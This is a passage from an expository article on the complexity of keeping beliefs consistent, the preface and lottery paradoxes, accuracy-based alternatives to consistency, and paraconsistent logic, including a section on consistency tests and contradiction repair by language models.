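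Their construction needs only two basic sentences, which allow four possible situations. The operator gives each situation a rank, which can be any whole number. One situation's rank encodes the current state of a simulated computer, and another's encodes the contents of its memory. Each pass through a fixed cycle of five revisions advances the computer by one step, and the agent gives up one particular belief exactly when the computer halts. Turing showed that no program can predict in general whether a computer will halt. So for some operators that satisfy all these postulates, no program can predict in general whether an agent will ever abandon a given belief, even when given all the news the agent will receive. The proof requires ranks with no upper limit, so it does not apply to an agent with a fixed amount of memory, and it does not establish how long a single revision takes.

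### Degrees of belief

An agent might try to avoid this by holding credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, instead of full beliefs. Its credences are *coherent* if some assignment of probabilities to the possible situations matches all of them. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in p, 0.6 in q and 0.1 in "p and q". Any two of these are coherent, but all three together are not, because they would give "p or q" a probability of 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

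Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that testing whether a list of credences is coherent is NP-complete. This is at least as hard as checking whether full beliefs are consistent, because a list of sentences is consistent exactly when credence 1 in each of them is coherent. It is not much harder, because if credences in k sentences are coherent, some probability assignment that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 situations agrees with them, and this assignment is a short proof of coherence.

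An agent that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network does not need to test them for coherence. The network stores the probability of each variable given the few variables it directly depends on, and every such network is coherent by construction. But computing how probable something is from the network is NP-hard, as Gregory Cooper proved in 1990. For any formula, one can build a network in which each basic sentence independently has probability one half and a further variable is true exactly when the formula is. The formula is consistent if and only if that variable has a probability above zero. Approximation does not help in the worst case, since Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating these probabilities to within a fixed error is also NP-hard. As with Horn clauses, inference is fast in some restricted networks, such as those shaped like a tree.

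### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

The completeness and hardness results above are theorems about how hard the problems are relative to one another. Concluding that the problems have no fast solution requires a further assumption.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method exists for consistency checking, for testing credences or for inference in Bayesian networks | P differs from NP |
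| Inference from all the largest consistent subsets is harder than consistency checking | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to its first level |
| Revised bases have no compact form in general | The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |
| Cut revision cannot always express preferences as compactly as linear revision | A small number of calls to an NP solver cannot replace about n calls |
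| First-order consistency is undecidable, some AGM contractions are uncomputable, and repeated revision can simulate any computer | Nothing unproved |

Whether P equals NP was still an open problem in December 2026. If they are equal, the whole polynomial hierarchy equals P, and even base revision that considers all the largest subsets takes only polynomial time. The nested conditionals that are PSPACE-complete might still be hard. A polynomial-time method could also be too slow to use, for example if its running time grew with the hundredth power of the number of beliefs. A proof that P differs from NP would show that some belief bases are hard to keep consistent, but not that an actual agent would ever have one.

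## Does intractability force inconsistency?

If an agent cannot check all its beliefs for conflicts, it will probably end up with some that conflict. Christopher Cherniak made a version of this argument in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), and the philosopher Gilbert Harman made another in *Change in View* (1986). The computer scientist Donald Perlis reached a similar conclusion in papers of 1986 and 1997, partly by a different route. The shared argument has four steps:

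1. A capable agent has a great many beliefs, in a language that can express "or", "not" and "every".
2. When it learns something, it keeps most of what it believed before.
3. Keeping so many beliefs consistent takes more computation than the agent has.
4. So some of its beliefs will contradict one another.

Step 4 does not follow without the further premise that the agent acquires false beliefs. True sentences never contradict one another, so an agent whose beliefs are all true is consistent even if it never checks. Perlis's *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency* describes many everyday ways an agent can acquire false beliefs. A household robot might misread a lock combination from a note smudged by rain, or someone might lie to it. A knock to its memory might replace a belief with its negation. It might leave the factory with conflicting beliefs, because the designers of a large knowledge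 base cannot prove that it is consistent.

False beliefs do not always conflict with other beliefs, but even rare conflicts add up. An agent with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of them. If one pair in ten million conflicts, the agent has about five contradictions. At the same rate, an agent with 100,000 beliefs has about 500.

### Memory and clutter

Cherniak's argument in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) depends more on memory than on complexity theory. It starts from a standard model in psychology, in which short-term memory holds about six items, long-term memory has no practical limit, and people can compare two beliefs only when both are in short-term memory. Searching all of long-term memory would take too long, so people group beliefs by subject and search only the groups that seem relevant.

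In one of Cherniak's examples, Smith lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame, but remembers one fact in connection with starting fires and the other in connection with seeing in the dark. If Smith also believes that looking into the tank this way is safe, these beliefs are inconsistent, but Smith doesn't notice because they never come to mind together.

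Cherniak argues that the benefits of this grouping outweigh its drawbacks. Without it, recall would be too poor for a person to act sensibly. With too many small, separate groups, a person would miss so many connections that we could doubt that they had beliefs at all. Cherniak therefore replaces perfect consistency with a *minimal consistency condition*, which requires an agent to eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs. The details depend on human memory. A computer can search its memory much faster, so it could compare more beliefs before having to leave any out.

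Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that a finite agent should not clutter its mind with trivial consequences of its beliefs, so it will leave many consequences underived, including some that would reveal a conflict. When people do find a conflict, they may lack the time or ability to work out the best response, and Harman thinks they should then sometimes accept the contradiction and try to isolate it. Removing it might also require them to give up too many beliefs, and Harman holds that one should not change one's beliefs more than necessary.

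*Change in View* turns these ideas into principles. According to Feldman's (1989) review, the principles are that people should avoid beliefs that are immediately inconsistent or that they recognise as inconsistent. They don't have to search for hidden conflicts. Feldman objects that Harman never makes clear what goal the principles serve, which makes them hard to assess. The goal matters because an agent that only wants to act well in the next hour has less reason to look for contradictions than one building a scientific theory.

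### Are the checks really infeasible?

The hardness theorems describe the worst case, and as the success of SAT solvers suggests, an agent may rarely meet it. Real conflicts may also be easy to separate from everything else. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, study how to keep as many claims as possible from a set that contains contradictions. The problem is NP-hard in general. But suppose we draw a graph of the claims and link two of them whenever they belong to the same minimal conflict, meaning a conflict that disappears if any one of its claims is removed. If this graph is close to a tree, an exact repair takes time that grows exponentially only with how far the graph is from a tree, and not with the number of claims. (This result assumes that one already has a list of the inconsistent combinations.)

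Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, study a related problem. They divide propositions into accepted and rejected ones so that those that fit together tend to end up in the same group and those that conflict in different groups. Finding the best division is also NP-hard, but they could always find it exactly for the small sets they used.

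Hard cases can look ordinary. Suppose a school has four rooms and five classes that meet at the same time, each in exactly one room. The timetable has ten entries, one for each pair of classes, stating that the two are in different rooms. Any nine entries can be true together, but all ten cannot, so checking them in pairs or even nine at a time would not reveal the inconsistency.

A person can find this contradiction by counting rooms, but most SAT solvers rely on a method called resolution, which combines two "or" sentences by cancelling a sentence in one against its negation in the other. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for contradictions of this kind, the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of rooms. With a few dozen rooms, a solver that has no way to count can fail to find the contradiction in the timetable. So whether an agent can feasibly check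 its beliefs for consistency depends on its methods as well as on the beliefs.

So step 3 is too strong. The theorems do not show that a particular agent will fail to keep its beliefs consistent.

### Agents that stay consistent by construction

An agent can also avoid the checks by storing its beliefs in a form that cannot contain a contradiction. A chess program that stores the board as 64 squares, each either empty or holding one piece, cannot represent a knight as both on e4 and not on e4. More generally, an agent could store one complete model of the world and believe whatever is true in that model. Its beliefs would always be consistent, however many it had.

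Keeping only a single model in memory is a problem because the model has to settle every question. If a detective with such a memory learns that either the butler or the cook committed the murder, it has to choose one, say the cook. If it then learns that the cook was abroad, it should conclude that the butler did it. But it can do so only if it also stored the original report, and fitting a model to a growing list of such reports is the satisfiability problem again. If it forgets the reports instead, it loses the conclusions that depend on them.

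Restricting the language has a similar drawback. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* gives an algorithm that finds any inconsistency in a set of simple "if a, then b" rules in time proportional to the size of the set. The algorithm also returns a cycle of rules that shows where the error is. If the rules lead from a to "not a" and back, then a can be neither true nor false. Perlis replies that such restrictions do not suit a commonsense agent, because it cannot choose what people will tell it or teach it. This is a good reason to want an expressive language, but it doesn't prove that an agent must have one. An agent could ignore whatever it cannot express, or store a simpler version, though it would then be less well informed.

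The agent might instead give up step 2 and drop beliefs freely. This makes consistency much easier, since most of the extra computation described in the previous section comes from preserving old beliefs. An agent that keeps only the latest report doesn't need to compare it with anything.

Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, defends keeping beliefs on economic grounds, since a stored belief may be useful later and may take more effort to work out again than to store. But the same reasoning can favour leaving a contradiction in place, since finding and removing it may not be worth the effort. Doyle notes that most AI research had tried to maintain consistency, often without regard for the effort required.

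An agent could also hold new information in a buffer and add it to its beliefs only after checking it. Perlis replies that an agent has no reason to favour old beliefs over new ones before it has weighed the evidence, so once it finds a conflict it has to suspend both. Perlis also argues that the agent learns which beliefs need a buffer only by finding the conflict, and that it cannot keep all its beliefs in buffers all the time.

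An agent that accepts the delay and puts every new report in the buffer will sometimes still need to act on a report before checking it. For example, a driver who hears that the bridge ahead has collapsed should stop before comparing the report with everything else she believes. If she does, an unchecked belief has guided her actions despite the buffer.

### Default reasoning

In *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, Perlis makes a separate argument that does not depend on complexity theory. It concerns *default reasoning*, in which an agent draws a conclusion because it knows nothing to the contrary. For example, an agent that is told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly. If it later learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it withdraws the conclusion.

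Perlis counts a sentence as a belief if the agent is willing to use it as a step in planning what to do. If you walk to where you parked your car without allowing for the chance that it is gone, you believe it is there, even if you would admit you are not certain. If you also check the bus timetable in case the car is missing, you believe only that it is probably there.

An earlier argument by David Israel held that a sensible agent believes that some of its beliefs are false, and so has inconsistent beliefs. Perlis found a gap in it. Suppose the agent believes p, q and "at least one of my beliefs is false". To derive a contradiction, it also has to know that these three are all the beliefs it has, and agents usually have no such complete list. Perlis therefore replaced "all my beliefs" with a list that an agent could plausibly keep, the conclusions it has reached by default. Suppose that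 an agent meets two conditions:

- It is *recollective*, meaning that it remembers all its past default conclusions and knows which ones it still accepts.
- It is *Socratic*, meaning that it believes at least one of the default conclusions it still accepts is false.

Let B₁ to Bₖ be the conclusions the agent still accepts. Because the agent is recollective, it knows it accepts no others. Because it is Socratic, it believes at least one of them is false, so it believes ¬(B₁ ∧ ... ∧ Bₖ). But it also believes each of B₁ to Bₖ, so its beliefs are inconsistent.

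For example, a zookeeper has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. The zookeeper won't leave any cage open and sees no reason to send any particular bird to the vet. But when the vet is late, the zookeeper worries, because some of the birds are bound to be ill and unable to fly. Perlis notes that this is a version of the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in their book but also believes the book contains an error.

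The zookeeper could refuse to combine the 1,000 conclusions into one sentence. This would prevent a flat contradiction, but the beliefs still could not all be true. Perlis calls such an agent *quasi-consistent*. Three well-known formal systems for default reasoning have trouble even with simpler statements that defaults have exceptions:

| System | What happens when one adds that some bird does not fly |
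|---|---|
| McDermott and Doyle's non-monotonic logic | If the added sentence says that a bird fails to fly although the default applies to it, the system becomes inconsistent. |
| Reiter's default logic | If the sentence is about a list of 1,000 birds, the system can conclude one by one that 999 of them fly, and must then conclude that the last one does not. |
| McCarthy's circumscription | The system no longer concludes that Tweety flies, since Tweety might be the exception. |

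The last two systems remain consistent, but they no longer give the ordinary conclusion about each bird.

The argument works only if the agent turns its guesses into all-or-nothing beliefs. A zookeeper with a credence of 0.99 that each bird can fly would keep every cage closed, because an escape would be a serious problem. The zookeeper could also coherently expect about ten birds in a thousand to be unable to fly. Perlis's definition does not count these credences as beliefs that the birds can fly.

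Harman would reply that agents cannot reason this way in general. According to Feldman, Harman objects to degrees of belief because updating them requires prior probabilities for an enormous number of combinations of propositions. Compact representations such as Bayesian networks weaken this reply, although inference from them is hard in the worst case. So Perlis's theorem does not assume limited computation, but limited computation is one reason an agent might use flat beliefs.

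Perlis also allows that the contradiction may be temporary. An agent that notices it can go back to treating its conclusions about the birds as tentative. Perlis expects agents to alternate between consistent and inconsistent states as they find and correct their errors.

### What the theorems support

The complexity theorems do not show that every capable agent has contradictory beliefs. If P differs from NP, they show that no agent can combine an expressive language, full retention of beliefs that don't conflict with the news, guaranteed consistency and fast answers in every case. It has to give up at least some of one of these:

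| What the agent limits | How it might do so | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | It stores one model of the world, or only simple rules. | It cannot record "the butler or the cook did it". |
| Retention | It discards many beliefs when it finds a conflict. | It loses useful beliefs that had nothing to do with the conflict. |
| Consistency | It checks only some combinations of beliefs. | It may have contradictions that it never finds. |
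| Speed | It finishes every check before it acts. | It may act too late. |

An agent can check its beliefs for consistency on some subjects and not on others. A bank's computer might check every change to an account before accepting it, but store customers' complaints without comparing them. If the agent uses full first-order logic, where consistency is undecidable, more time will not enable it to check every possible set of beliefs.

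An agent could check as many of its beliefs as it has time for, repair every conflict it discovers, and still miss some contradictions. Intractability therefore gives it a reason, at most, to accept the risk of undetected contradictions. It would need a further reason to tolerate contradictions it has found.

Intractability can sometimes give an agent a further reason to tolerate a conflict it has found, because the agent may still not know which belief to drop. If choosing well would take a week and the agent has to act today, it may do better to leave the conflict in place and avoid relying on the beliefs involved. This justifies delaying the repair, which the agent could still make later. Perlis regards detected contradictions as useful, because an agent can learn from them that something it believes is wrong and needs investigation.

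An agent cannot isolate a contradiction it has not found, so any protection against undetected contradictions has to apply to its reasoning in general. Perlis suggests that an agent with deeply hidden conflicts should avoid long chains of inference, because they could spread contradictions more widely than the agent could repair. Perlis thinks this may be a minor restriction in everyday reasoning, where most chains are short.

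A more capable agent could check more of its beliefs for consistency, but some limit would remain. A computer that is a million times faster can compare a thousand times as many beliefs in pairs, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of beliefs. If it checks consistency with a truth table, the same speedup lets it handle only about twenty more basic sentences. Better algorithms often help more than speed. But a more capable agent may also learn more and use a richer language, so it could have more or fewer contradictions than a weaker one.

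### Contradictions in language models

Applying this to language models requires a definition of belief, because a model does not store a list of sentences to inspect. The simplest tests treat a model's answer to a question as its belief, so a model that accepts both a claim and its negation counts as having contradictory beliefs. He et al. cite *Logical consistency of large language models in fact-checking* (Ghosh et al., 2025) as evidence that language models are logically inconsistent on complex queries. But an answer may depend on the question's wording, so two conflicting answers are weak evidence of two stable beliefs.

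Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a stricter definition of belief. They asked each model for 16 judgements and decisions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and repeated this for 500 cases in each of three subjects. For each case, they inferred a single number representing the model's degree of belief. If the number inferred from some of the answers predicts the others well, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief.

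For the most capable models, predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was much lower for weaker models. This suggests that models become more coherent as they become more capable, at least about one question at a time. The result does not show whether their beliefs about different questions could all be true together.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So when two runs of one model contradict each other, they may be more like two people who thought about the question separately than one person with contradictory beliefs.

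He and colleagues tested a related skill, which is whether models can find and repair contradictions in claims that someone gives them. Their procedure, called QXR, uses a language model as a judge of consistency, although the judge makes mistakes:

1. Ask the model whether the whole set of claims is consistent.
2. If it is not, split the set and test the parts to narrow down a minimal conflict. If each half is consistent alone, keep one half in view while narrowing down the other.
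3. Remove a small group of claims that includes at least one from every conflict found.
4. Repeat until the model finds no more conflicts.

With a perfect judge, narrowing down a conflict takes few questions. The number needed grows with the size of the conflict times the logarithm of the number of claims.

One test used sets of 24 to 32 claims with two to six pairs of contradictory claims added. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 directly for the largest consistent subset, it kept 57% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 97% when it used QXR. Most of the other models also removed valid claims along with the contradictory ones when asked directly. But on a second dataset, Opus 4.6 kept 98% when asked directly and 96% with QXR, so the procedure does not always help. All these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may do better without QXR.

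These experiments measure how well models handle other people's claims, so they do not show whether the models' own beliefs conflict. They are more relevant to an AI agent that stores what it learns as written notes and uses a model to keep them consistent. In a third test, each set had 30 retrieved passages with ten known conflicts. QXR should have removed between 7% and 15% of the passages it kept, depending on the model. An agent that relied on such a judge could find no conflicts after its repairs and still have contradictory notes.

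## Inconsistent beliefs that more computing would not remove

Perlis's zookeeper believed that each of 1,000 birds could fly and also that some of them could not. Faster reasoning would not have removed the inconsistency, because nothing the zookeeper knew showed which birds could not fly. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1960s, mostly through the preface paradox and the lottery paradox. In both, the agent may have unlimited computing power and perfectly coherent credences, and lacks only evidence.

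### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, notes that some academic authors write in their prefaces that their books certainly contain mistakes. Such an author believes every claim in the book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. The author knows these beliefs cannot all be true, yet each belief seems reasonable.

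For example, a historian makes 100 claims in a book, has credence 0.99 in each, and treats them as independent. Her credence that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so her credence that the book contains an error is about 0.63, which may be too low to count as belief. If belief requires a credence of 0.9, she needs 230 claims before she believes there is an error, and if it requires 0.99, she needs 459. Fewer claims are enough if the errors tend not to occur together. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) points out that credence 0.99 in each of 100 claims is compatible with any credence in their conjunction.

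One of Makinson's own examples is R. L. Wilder's 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics. An agent with unlimited computation could check every proof in that book and correct the faulty ones, so a history book is a better case. The agent could not correct a history book just by thinking harder, because the errors depend on what happened and on which documents survive.

### The lottery paradox

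Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and the organisers have drawn the winner but not yet announced it. The probability that ticket 1 has lost is 0.999. If that is high enough for belief, an agent should believe that ticket 1 has lost, and the same reasoning applies to every other ticket. But the agent also believes that one of the tickets has won, so its beliefs cannot all be true.

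The agent now has 1,001 beliefs that cannot all be true, although any 1,000 of them could be. It also knows that exactly 1,000 are true and one is false, whichever ticket has won.

### The premises that conflict

Three plausible principles about belief lead to the trouble:

1. **Threshold:** an agent should believe a sentence exactly when its credence in it reaches some fixed threshold below 1, such as 0.9.
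2. **Closure under conjunction:** an agent that believes p and believes q should also believe p ∧ q.
3. **Consistency:** a rational agent's beliefs can all be true together.

The philosopher Richard Foley named the first principle the *Lockean thesis*, after hints of it in John Locke. The second is built into AGM.

The threshold principle and consistency conflict in the lottery even without closure. Closure makes the conflict worse, because an agent that keeps joining its beliefs together ends up believing that every ticket has lost while also believing that one has won. These two beliefs contradict each other, and the first violates the threshold principle because the agent has credence 0 in it. Rejecting closure stops the agent from believing any single sentence that contradicts itself or another belief, but its beliefs as a whole remain inconsistent.

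Makinson tentatively keeps consistency as a standard for whole sets of beliefs. Each of the author's beliefs is rational on its own, but the set is not, and it is a mistake to infer that the set is rational because each belief is. Makinson admits the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. If each belief was rational to begin with, it is hard to see which ones to change.

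### Giving up closure

Kyburg kept the threshold and rejected closure. He later called the urge to conjoin everything one believes "conjunctivitis". On his view, an agent may draw consequences from any one of its beliefs, but it may not assume that the conjunction of many beliefs is also believable. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent can believe that tickets 1 to 100 have all lost, since the probability is exactly 0.9, but it should not believe this of tickets 1 to 101, because the probability is then below the threshold.

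Foley accepted the same result and held that an agent can rationally have a large body of jointly inconsistent beliefs. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), argued that logic governs an agent's credences through the rules of probability and does not separately require consistency or closure of its full beliefs. The preface illustrates their case against closure. If the historian had to believe the conjunction of her claims, she would have to believe that she had written a book without a mistake. If everyone else in her field has failed to do that, she would also have to believe that she was the first to succeed.

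Even if inconsistency is sometimes acceptable, proof by contradiction can still give an agent reason to drop a belief, because the threshold rules out small sets of inconsistent beliefs. If n beliefs cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possible situation, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. With a threshold t, each of those probabilities is at most 1 − t, so n must be at least 1/(1 − t). That is 10 beliefs for a threshold of 0.9 and 100 for a threshold of 0.99. For example, nobody with coherent credences could believe at the 0.9 level that Ann is taller than Bo, Bo than Cy and Cy than Ann, because credences in the three can average at most two thirds.

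### Replacing consistency with a requirement based on accuracy

If consistency is too strict, something should take its place, since some combinations of beliefs are clearly bad. Easwaran derives a replacement from the idea that an agent wants true beliefs and wants to avoid false ones. Suppose it gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and gets nothing for a sentence it does not believe. The requirement is then:

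*No other set of beliefs would score at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one.*

The requirement rules out a set of beliefs if the agent could know, without further evidence, that it would do no worse by holding another set and might do better. Suppose a true belief adds R to the score and a false one subtracts W. When W is larger than R, believing both p and ¬p always violates the requirement, because the pair scores R − W, which is negative, and believing neither scores zero.

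The threshold follows from the same scoring. With credence c in p, the expected score from believing p is cR − (1 − c)W. This is zero or more exactly when c is at least W/(R + W), so an agent with R = 1 and W = 9 should have a threshold of 0.9. Because the total score is a sum, the agent maximises its expected total by applying this test to each sentence separately. The resulting beliefs meet the requirement even when they are inconsistent. Provided that every situation has positive probability, a set of beliefs that did at least as well in every situation and better in one would have a higher expected score, and no set has a higher expected score than the agent's.

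In the lottery, these are the scores with R = 1 and W = 9:

| What the agent believes | Score |
|---|---|
| Every ticket has lost, taken one at a time, and some ticket has won | 991, whichever ticket has won |
| The same, but with no opinion on ticket 7 | 1,000 if ticket 7 has won and 990 otherwise, so 990.01 on average |
| Only that some ticket has won | 1 |

The inconsistent set in the first row has a higher expected score than either consistent set. Closure requires adding the belief that every ticket has lost, which would certainly lower the agent's score by nine points.

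Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in *Accuracy, Coherence and Evidence* (2015), consider a simpler agent that believes or disbelieves every sentence and counts its errors. The requirement on this agent is strictly weaker than consistency. Consistent beliefs always meet it, because there is at least one situation where they make no errors and any other set would make at least one. Some inconsistent beliefs also meet it. In a three-ticket lottery with one winner, the agent can believe that each ticket has lost, since each of those beliefs has a probability of two thirds. More generally, its beliefs meet the requirement whenever some assignment of probabilities makes each of them more likely true than false.

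The weak point in the argument is the assumption that W is larger than R. Siscoe's survey *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* reports an objection by Florian Steinberger and Mattias Skipper that a concern for accuracy cannot justify this assumption. If R and W were equal, believing both p and ¬p would be as good as believing neither, and if R were larger, believing both would be better. Philosophers seem to choose W > R because believing a contradiction is obviously irrational, but the accuracy argument was supposed to explain why it is irrational. Matthew Hewson's repair counts only the situations that the agent's beliefs leave open. Inconsistent beliefs leave none open, so the repair brings back closure and no longer solves either paradox. Steinberger and Skipper seem right that accuracy alone does not determine how much worse an error is than a missed truth. But if an agent is more averse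 to error by any amount, the rest of the derivation follows.

Another dispute is whether beliefs should be scored on truth. Siscoe describes unpublished work by Julien Dutant and Fitelson that rewards a belief only if the agent is in a position to know it. Most philosophers think that nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost, so an agent scored this way has no beliefs about individual tickets, and the lottery causes no inconsistency. The historian, though, probably is in a position to know most of her claims, so she should still believe each one and also believe that there is a mistake somewhere. The preface paradox is therefore harder to remove than the lottery paradox. Carter and Goldstein, in *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, reach the opposite conclusion. They use the principle that making an agent's evidence more accurate never reduces what it knows, and this principle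 implies that nobody can be justified in believing a set of mutually inconsistent claims. Someone who is sure that the historian is justified could equally take this as a reason to doubt the principle.

Even the weaker requirement excludes some beliefs that people find tempting. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022), which defends some kinds of inconsistency as rational, discusses a smoker who resolves to quit for the fourth time. His record suggests that he will smoke again. But whether he does is up to him, which gives him a different kind of reason to believe that he won't. If he believes both that he will and that he won't, his beliefs directly contradict each other, and he cannot coherently give both a credence above one half. A defence of the smoker would have to appeal to something besides accuracy, such as the value of not giving up on himself.

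### Keeping both consistency and closure

The most direct way to keep both principles is to raise the threshold to 1, so that an agent believes only what it is certain of. Siscoe lists Gärdenfors (one of the founders of AGM), Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco as supporters of this view. On this view, the agent has no beliefs about individual tickets, and the historian believes hardly anything in her own book. The view also makes it hard to explain how someone can be more confident of one belief than of another.

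Hannes Leitgeb's *stability theory*, developed in papers from 2013 onwards, allows belief without certainty. It says that a belief should remain more probable than not whatever the agent learns, as long as the new information is compatible with what the agent believes. Let S be the set of situations in which all the agent's beliefs are true. If S has a probability below 1, the beliefs are stable exactly when each situation in S is more probable than all the situations outside S put together. The agent believes whatever is true throughout S, so its beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction. It also believes exactly those sentences that are at least as probable as S, because any sentence that is false somewhere in S is less probable than S.

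The difficulty is that stability depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it distinguishes 1,000 situations, one for each possible winner, the only stable set S is the one that contains them all. Omitting even one ticket puts a probability of 0.001 outside S, and no ticket inside S has a higher probability than that. So the agent believes only that some ticket has won. But if it asks only whether ticket 7 has won, it distinguishes just two situations, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and can believe that ticket 7 has lost. It gives up this belief as soon as it asks which ticket has won, although it has learned nothing.

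The preface case limits belief even more. If the historian distinguishes every combination of true and false among her 100 independent claims, the strongest thing she can stably believe is that at least one of them is true. If she distinguishes only the number of errors, she can believe that there are at most three, with a credence of about 0.98, but then she has no beliefs about any particular claim. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and these results support that.

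The same article discusses a rival theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, which also keeps consistency and closure. Their agent rules out a possibility when another is more probable by a large enough ratio. This can lead to the opposite problem. A book with no errors is 99 times as probable as a book whose only error is in one particular claim. An agent that rules out possibilities at odds of 50 to 1 would therefore believe that the entire book is correct, even though its credence in that is 0.37.

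| Who | Fixed threshold below 1 | Closure under conjunction | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyburg, Foley, Christensen | Keep | Reject | Reject for large sets of beliefs |
| Easwaran, Fitelson | Keep, derived from accuracy | Reject | Replace with the accuracy requirement |
| Gärdenfors, Clarke, Greco | Reject, since the threshold is 1 | Keep | Keep |
| Leitgeb | Reject, since the threshold varies with context | Keep within a context | Keep within a context |

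### Whether credences alone are enough

One could also say that the historian never had a problem, because her credences are coherent and only credences matter. Siscoe names Richard Jeffrey, Mark Kaplan, Patrick Maher, Richard Pettigrew and Stephen Stich as philosophers who have at least entertained the idea that beliefs do not exist.

Easwaran thinks this reply raises more questions than it answers. It is unclear what credences are, whether anyone's could be infinitely precise real numbers, and why they should obey the rules of probability. Actual agents also fall short of those rules, and testing credences for coherence is NP-complete. Easwaran instead treats beliefs as real and credences as a convenient summary of which sentences an agent believes. Kevin Dorst starts from nearly the same mathematics but concludes that credences are basic and beliefs are a kind of guess, so the mathematics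 alone does not show which view is right.

Another argument for full beliefs is that agents need them for planning. A traveller who believes that the train leaves at nine and that the walk takes twenty minutes can decide when to set out without assigning a probability to every combination of delays. Julia Staffel argues that beliefs simplify reasoning by letting people ignore small chances of error, and that this benefit may justify a little incoherence. Full beliefs also help communication, because a reader can do more with 100 plain statements than with a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways they could be true or false.

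Planning tends to support closure, however, at least for short plans. The traveller relies on both of her beliefs at once. If a plan rests on ten independent beliefs, each with credence 0.99, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%, but with a hundred such beliefs it falls to about 37%. Anyone who rejects closure because of the preface paradox needs to explain why it is usually safe to combine a few beliefs but not many, and the threshold view does explain this.

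Foley seems to assume that the only alternative to inconsistent beliefs is abolishing belief. A review of the essay collection *Degrees of Belief* disputes this and describes a third option, from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which an agent has both full beliefs and credences. The full beliefs are closed under conjunction and determine what the agent considers possible, and the credences are spread over those possibilities. The historian might fully believe that the documents in front of her exist, and have only credences about what they prove.

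The credence-only reply is most convincing for an agent with unlimited computation, which can plan with its whole probability distribution and has no need to ignore small chances. It might still tell listeners with less computing power that "the train leaves at nine", but it can assert this without having any attitude beyond a high credence. The paradoxes therefore show that an agent with full beliefs and a threshold below 1 can be inconsistent through no fault in its reasoning, but not that every capable agent must have beliefs of that kind.

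### Knowing about an error without being able to find it

If Smith had noticed the conflict in Cherniak's example of the match and the petrol tank, it would have been obvious which belief to drop. The historian has noticed the conflict in her beliefs, which Johnston describes as one between reasoning about particular matters and reasoning about how reliable such reasoning is. She cannot find out which claim is wrong by thinking further about either. She needs evidence, which computation cannot replace. A visit to an archive might provide it, and the announcement of the winning number would resolve the conflict in the lottery case at once.

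Making her beliefs consistent anyway would do her little good. Suppose her book has 459 claims, so with the preface she has 460 inconsistent beliefs. There are 460 largest consistent subsets, each leaving out one belief. If she keeps only the beliefs that all these subsets share, she keeps none, although she expects about 454 of her claims to be true. If she drops one claim at random, her beliefs become consistent, because that claim might have been the only false one, but she still expects between four and five errors among the remaining claims. If she drops the preface belief instead, she gives up a belief in which she has credence 0.99.

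She therefore has a reason to leave the inconsistency in place until she has the evidence to find the errors. Acting on such beliefs could lose her money for certain, depending on how she bets, which a later section examines. But she cannot reason as though all her beliefs were certain, because by explosion every sentence follows from the 460 taken together. With a threshold of 0.99, a conclusion drawn from ten of her beliefs has credence of at least 0.9, but one drawn from a hundred might have credence zero. So she must track how many uncertain premises an argument uses, even when every step is valid.

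## Paraconsistent logic: reasoning with contradictions without deriving everything

The historian cannot apply classical logic to all 460 of her beliefs at once, and an agent whose sources disagree has the same problem. Both could use a *paraconsistent logic*, a logic without explosion. The two logics described here give up *disjunctive syllogism*, the last step in the derivation of explosion, which infers q from p ∨ q and ¬p. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) lists other approaches, including one that keeps an agent from joining p and q into p ∧ q.

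### The Logic of Paradox

Thomas (2013), in *LP⇒*, traces the Logic of Paradox, or LP, to work by Florencio Asenjo in 1966 and Graham Priest in 1979. In LP every sentence has one of three values: true, false, or both. Negation swaps true and false and leaves "both" unchanged. The tables for "and" and "or" are:

| p ∧ q | q is true | q is both | q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p is true** | true | both | false |
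| **p is both** | both | both | false |
| **p is false** | false | false | false |

| p ∨ q | q is true | q is both | q is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p is true** | true | true | true |
| **p is both** | true | both | both |
| **p is false** | true | both | false |

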